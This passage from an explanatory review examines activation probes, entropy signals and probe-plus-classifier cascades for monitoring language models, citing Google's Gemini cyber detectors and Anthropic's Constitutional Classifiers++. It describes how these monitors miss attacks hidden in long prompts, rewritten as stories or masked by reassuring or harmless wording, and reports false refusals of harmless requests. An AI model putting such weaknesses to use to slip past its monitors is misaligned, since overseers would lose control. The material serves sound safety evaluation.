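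Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) both use a second model to describe the first model's activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into the second model while that model answers a question or completes a sentence. LIT trains the second model to answer questions about activations from every token. On an existing benchmark of general facts, LIT with Llama-3.1-8B had an average accuracy of 64%, the same as an ordinary copy of the model that read the original text and received no activations. The benchmark therefore could not show whether the descriptions used anything beyond the text.

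For a stricter test, the researchers trained the first model on PersonaQA, a set of biographies they wrote about imaginary people. Each person had six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. In one version, the attributes matched what the person's name might suggest, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, and LIT named the right country 3% of the time. The descriptions also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the first model had learned, so the second model was evidently guessing from the names.

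The final version used invented attributes as well as invented people, so associations with real names couldn't help. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the biographies | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model that produced the activations | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Only the describing model | 37% | 27% |

For the last two rows, the describing model had learned about a larger set of people, and each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers are lucky guesses. Patchscopes also gets one attempt per layer and counts as correct if any of them is right. Even so, the describing model did about as well whether or not the first model had seen the biographies. A moderator using either tool could get specific details about a person and wrongly conclude that the monitored model had stored them.

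Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations for 160 people and tested it on another 40, where its average accuracy was 25%. Because the probe itself contains no biographies, they think this information probably came from the activations. The evidence is fairly weak, because a probe can also score above 10% by always predicting the most common value. Applying the same probe to a model that had never read the biographies would show how much of the score came from such guesses.

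The same confusion could arise with the drug dose. If the describing model is newer than the monitored one, it might report the revised dose even though the monitored model has stored only the old one. The moderator would get the right dose but would wrongly believe that the monitored model had learned it. Giving the newer model the original text would be a simpler way to check the dose.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

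If the weights hold the deciding fact but the activation doesn't show it, prompted probing may help. It works in the same way as David and Fomin's added instructions, using a question such as whether the output contains a private person's phone number. As the model processes the question, its layers may retrieve what the weights store about the number and move it to the token that the probe reads.

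Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probing helped most when there were few labelled examples. They also tested it on the model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4o. With enough training data, every kind of probe detected wrong answers substantially better than asking the model did. However, they kept only questions for which five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, so a probe could do well by recognising difficult questions without judging the answers.

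It is also unclear how much the added question retrieves from the weights. Tillman and Mossing compared prompted probing with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features. They trained a classifier on each feature's highest value over the passage. With plenty of training data, the classifier did about as well as prompted probing, although it can only use information that the activations already contain. They conclude that facts stored in the weights but absent from the activations may not help much with monitoring. Their harassment and violence tasks are a poor test of this, because those harms are usually visible in the text. Tasks involving phone numbers or accusations against named people would be a better test.

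Questioning the model cannot retrieve a fact that its weights lack. If a moderator asks whether the drug dose is current, the model may confirm the old figure. An external lookup can supply the current guidance, which can be used to check the answer or added to the conversation. If it is added, the activations could reflect the mismatch between the two doses, but a linear probe might not detect it, because the probes failed to apply a stated rule to a case. A program that compares the two numbers would be more reliable.

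Lookup is less conclusive in the other two cases. A court record can confirm that the mayor was guilty, but the absence of a record doesn't prove that the accusation is false. A phone directory may omit the private numbers that most need protection.

Because lookups take time, Mason and Anand measured how well different signals work for choosing which answers to check. Without checks, the four models answered correctly or appropriately abstained 75.8% of the time. The table shows how this rate changed when a check replaced each fabrication it found with an abstention. In the last column, the system also looked up whether cited sources existed.

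| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Assuming that every check corrected any error it found, 59% of the answers selected by entropy at the 10% level were wrong, compared with 34% of those selected by length and 24% of those selected at random. Selecting by entropy directed the checks to answers that were more likely to be wrong, but the correct facts came from the checks. The citation lookup made little difference overall because few questions involved citations. Its gain of 1.6 points at the 30% level is about 13 of the 800 answers. Such a lookup also can't show that a real source supports the claim it is cited for.

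A probe can help decide when a lookup is necessary. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a request needs information from an external source. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe was right for 97.3% of 920 test queries. They also wrote queries with misleading wording, such as one that asks for a figure from a report titled "Current Stock" but already includes that figure. On these queries, the probes beat the best text classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so the probes weren't just reacting to words such as "current".

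But Choo and colleagues based their labels on the query, not on what the model had stored. They counted SimpleQA questions as answerable without an external source, although models often get them wrong. Their probe can detect that a question about a footballer's current club needs a lookup, but nothing in an ordinary question about a drug's dose would show that the answer had changed since training.

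When a fact can change and an outdated version could do serious harm, checking every answer is safer than relying on a warning signal from the model. In the earlier example, looking up all 1,000 doses would find the 20 outdated ones, while looking up 300 chosen by a signal unrelated to the revisions would find about six. A simple text classifier can flag answers that contain a dose for checking, without having to detect whether the dose is wrong.

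## Probes in deployed systems and what each signal costs

A probe that makes too many mistakes to block text on its own can still flag conversations for a larger model to check. Google tested this arrangement for Gemini, and Anthropic built it into its safeguards for Claude. Both companies measured their own systems, largely on private data, so outsiders can't reproduce most of the results.

### Very long prompts at Google

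Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks before Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. Such requests closely resemble requests for help with legitimate security work. The researchers trained probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested them on inputs that were rare or missing in the training data. These included conversations that became malicious over several turns, jailbreaks, and prompts of up to a million tokens that combined a harmful request with whole code repositories.

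The table shows results for the long prompts and for attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The weighted error combines the error rates on all the test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
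| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, because averaging hides a short harmful passage. The attention probe had a similar problem, because a huge number of harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones even if each harmless token gets very little weight. A probe that took the highest moving average found the attacks in long prompts, but longer prompts give it more chances to raise a false alarm. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

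Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the fourth row for further tests. It passes each activation through a small neural network, uses attention to average the scores within every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The design that coped with long prompts is therefore not linear. The comparison may also understate how well linear probes can perform. On public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same setup had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to settings tuned for larger probes.

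Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better than the selected design. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

In the paper's results table, one of the probes has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and better only than the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the probe outperforms every language model tested.

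A cascade uses the probe to decide cases with very low or very high scores and a prompted Gemini model to classify the rest. When the cascade passed 8% of prompts to Gemini Flash, its weighted error was lower than either detector's alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

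These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not from live use. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Token smoothing and the loss at Anthropic

Google's study covered only prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also scores the reply while Claude writes it, so the system can stop an answer about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons partway through. Its probe uses activations from every layer.

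During training, the method averages the probe's raw scores (before the sigmoid) over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose one harmless token scores 8 and the 15 around it each score −4. On its own, that token would have a harm probability above 0.999. The average of all 16 is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.04. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

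The loss then weights each position by its smoothed score z:

weight at position t = exp(z at t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If three positions have smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2, their weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. In a harmful conversation, the two low scores might come from an innocent opening. They add almost nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push them up. In a harmless conversation, the score of 2 is a false alarm and receives nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm is enough to end a reply.

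Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract weapons information from a model. It set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is consistent with other probes' false alarms on matched harmless prompts.

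By the paper's estimate, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe and the fine-tuned classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system uses both. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The next table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

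| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

With the probe added, the system used about an eighth of the compute of the two-classifier cascade, but the share of traffic refused rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The paper's abstract emphasises that 0.05% is a low rate, and its introduction compares it with 0.38% for a system published in 2025, but most of the drop from 0.38% came before Anthropic added a probe.

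The evidence on jailbreaks is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so a count of one doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. The result does suggest that the large saving didn't cause an obvious loss of protection.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would pass 55,000 to the classifier and the system would refuse 500. Blocking everything the probe escalated would produce about 110 times as many refusals. The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the 500 were harmful, but wrongful refusals could make up at most one exchange in 2,000.

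### What happens after an alarm

An alarm doesn't have to block anything. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to vetted partners because of its cybersecurity skills, Anthropic describes probes for three categories of use:

- Prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, where harmless requests should be very rare.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, where some requests are harmless but an attacker could do significant damage.
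- Dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities, where harmless requests are common.

The probes monitored all three categories but blocked nothing, so that the partners could use the model for defence. For widely available models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual use. Having different rules for different users partly addresses the problem that legitimate and malicious users can type the same question. The probe identifies the type of request, and the access rules take into account information about the user that the conversation doesn't contain.

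Anthropic reports that when its cyber classifiers detect cyber use in Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block some harmless requests as a precaution. Anthropic uses the word "classifier" for both probes and separate models, so these safeguards may not be probes.

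SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI, too, uses activation classifiers at every sampled token and escalates anomalies for further checks.

### Choosing uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe escalates the most suspicious exchanges. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes monitor, built on Llama-3.3-70B, instead sends a language model the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, escalating 40% of conversations worked as well as running that model alone on all of them. The cascade nearly matched the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, while using much less compute.

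How well the median rule works depends on how common high-stakes conversations are. They made up half of each test set, so the median score was near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the rule would send clearly low-stakes conversations to the larger model instead of uncertain ones. A developer would need to use realistic traffic to choose which range of scores counts as uncertain.

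Single words could also mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". Reassuring words lowered the score of prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". When a prompt asked for a Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people, the harmless request also lowered the score.

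If a misleading word makes the probe confidently wrong, a cascade that escalates only uncertain cases won't catch the error. More representative training data may help. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe's AUROC, and with more examples the probe surpassed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing language models on the same examples, so those models might have improved too.

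### A probe as the only moderator

Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, tested a probe that classifies outputs without running a second model. They trained it on activations from layer 21 of an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, using labels from the guard model Qwen3Guard. They compared it with two guard models on 1,000 BeaverTails responses, half of which people had labelled unsafe.

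| Detector | F1 | Extra memory | Extra operations per response | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.50 | 8 MB | 0.6 billion | 0.1 ms |
| Probe, tuned threshold | 0.795 | 8 MB | 0.6 billion | 0.1 ms |
| Guard that reads during generation | About 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 1.3–8.0 trillion | 40–54 ms |
| Guard that reads the finished response | About 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 1.3–8.0 trillion | 450–600 ms |

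With the tuned threshold, the probe caught 79% of the unsafe responses, and 80% of its alarms were correct. On 500 unsafe and 500 safe responses, it would raise about 395 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. The default threshold reduced the false-positive rate to about 3% but caught only 35% of the unsafe responses. BeaverTails concentrates on sensitive questions, so everyday chats would probably produce fewer false alarms. Even so, these results better support using the probe to select responses for a guard model, as Li and Xue also suggest, than letting it decide alone.

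The probe also had a hidden layer, so it was not linear. Replacing it with a linear probe reduced the F1 score for agreement with Qwen3Guard from 0.941 to 0.892. The gap was wider for text that disguised harmful words, for example by swapping letters or using Chinese words that sound alike.

The probe's main advantage was how early it stopped unsafe responses. On Li and Xue's Chinese test set, it interrupted about 92% of them within the first fifth of their tokens. Scoring every second token worked about as well as scoring every token. Scoring every fifth token reduced F1 by 2 to 6 points, and with wider gaps the probe missed many short unsafe passages.

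A more complex detector may lose less accuracy than a linear probe. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds a module with 15.6 million parameters to Qwen3-8B and uses internal representations from several layers and tokens. The paper reports that its detection during generation is competitive with separate guard models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The module is far smaller than those guard models but much larger than a linear probe, which has only a few thousand parameters per layer.

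### Training with few harmful examples

Li and Xue could label hundreds of thousands of conversations automatically, but for a rare or new harm, a developer may have only a handful of confirmed cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten positive examples. They compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonest answers).

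The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC gain almost disappeared. The extra negatives probably cover more of the variation in ordinary texts, so the probe is less likely to rely on an incidental feature of three positive examples instead of the target.

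GPT-4o-mini could also write more positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

These averages come from the five best types of probe. Neither task involved harmful content in the usual sense, and spam is a familiar concept for a language model. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. A developer with five examples of a new kind of fraud should include as many ordinary conversations as possible in training, but can't assume the probe will recognise the next version of the fraud.

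### Access, delay and upkeep

The table compares the practical requirements of a linear probe and next-token entropy with those of a guard model that already exists.

| | Linear probe | Next-token entropy | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | To train the probe and set a threshold | To set the direction and threshold | To check or adjust the threshold |
| Access | The model's activations | Its output probabilities | The text |
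| Delay | Usually negligible | Usually negligible | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| After a model update | Refit and set a new threshold | Set a new threshold | Usually keep the guard, but check its errors |

Computation is little reason to prefer entropy to a probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe at one layer takes about 8,000 operations per token. Entropy takes a few hundred thousand, because it is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Both are trivial compared with the roughly 16 billion operations the model takes to process the token.

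Measuring entropy over a long user prompt takes extra compute, because a server normally calculates output probabilities only where it has to generate a token. Calculating them for the whole prompt would add about a billion operations per prompt token, whereas a probe uses activations the server has already computed.

Estimating entropy requires less access to a model than running a probe. A company that uses another company's model through an API usually can't obtain the activations a probe needs, but it may receive the probabilities of the most likely tokens and can estimate entropy from those. Google and Anthropic control their own models, so they can use either signal.

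The work needed to update a probe when the model changes depends on what its training labels describe. If they describe the text, a developer can run the same labelled conversations through the updated model and refit the probe. If they describe the old model's behaviour, such as whether it was about to comply, the developer needs new labels. A probe that isn't refitted can fail on the updated model. In Llorente-Saguer's test on Gemma-3-1B, a probe from the base model missed most harmful prompts after instruction training.

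An entropy detector has no weights to refit, but its threshold can still become wrong. In tests by Shen and colleagues, safe refusals had almost twice as much entropy in Qwen2.5-3B as in Llama-3.1-8B, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Changing the sampling temperature can also make a threshold unsuitable, even if the model stays the same.

Neither Google nor Anthropic describes output entropy as part of these safeguards against harmful content. Kramár and colleagues, McKenzie and colleagues, Li and Xue, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* compare their probes with language-model classifiers and other probes, not with entropy. Their results show that probes can save a great deal of computation, but not that entropy would have done worse. A developer could test this in a shadow deployment by recording entropy alongside the probe's score, then checking whether entropy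 identifies harmful replies that the probe misses at the same false-positive rate.
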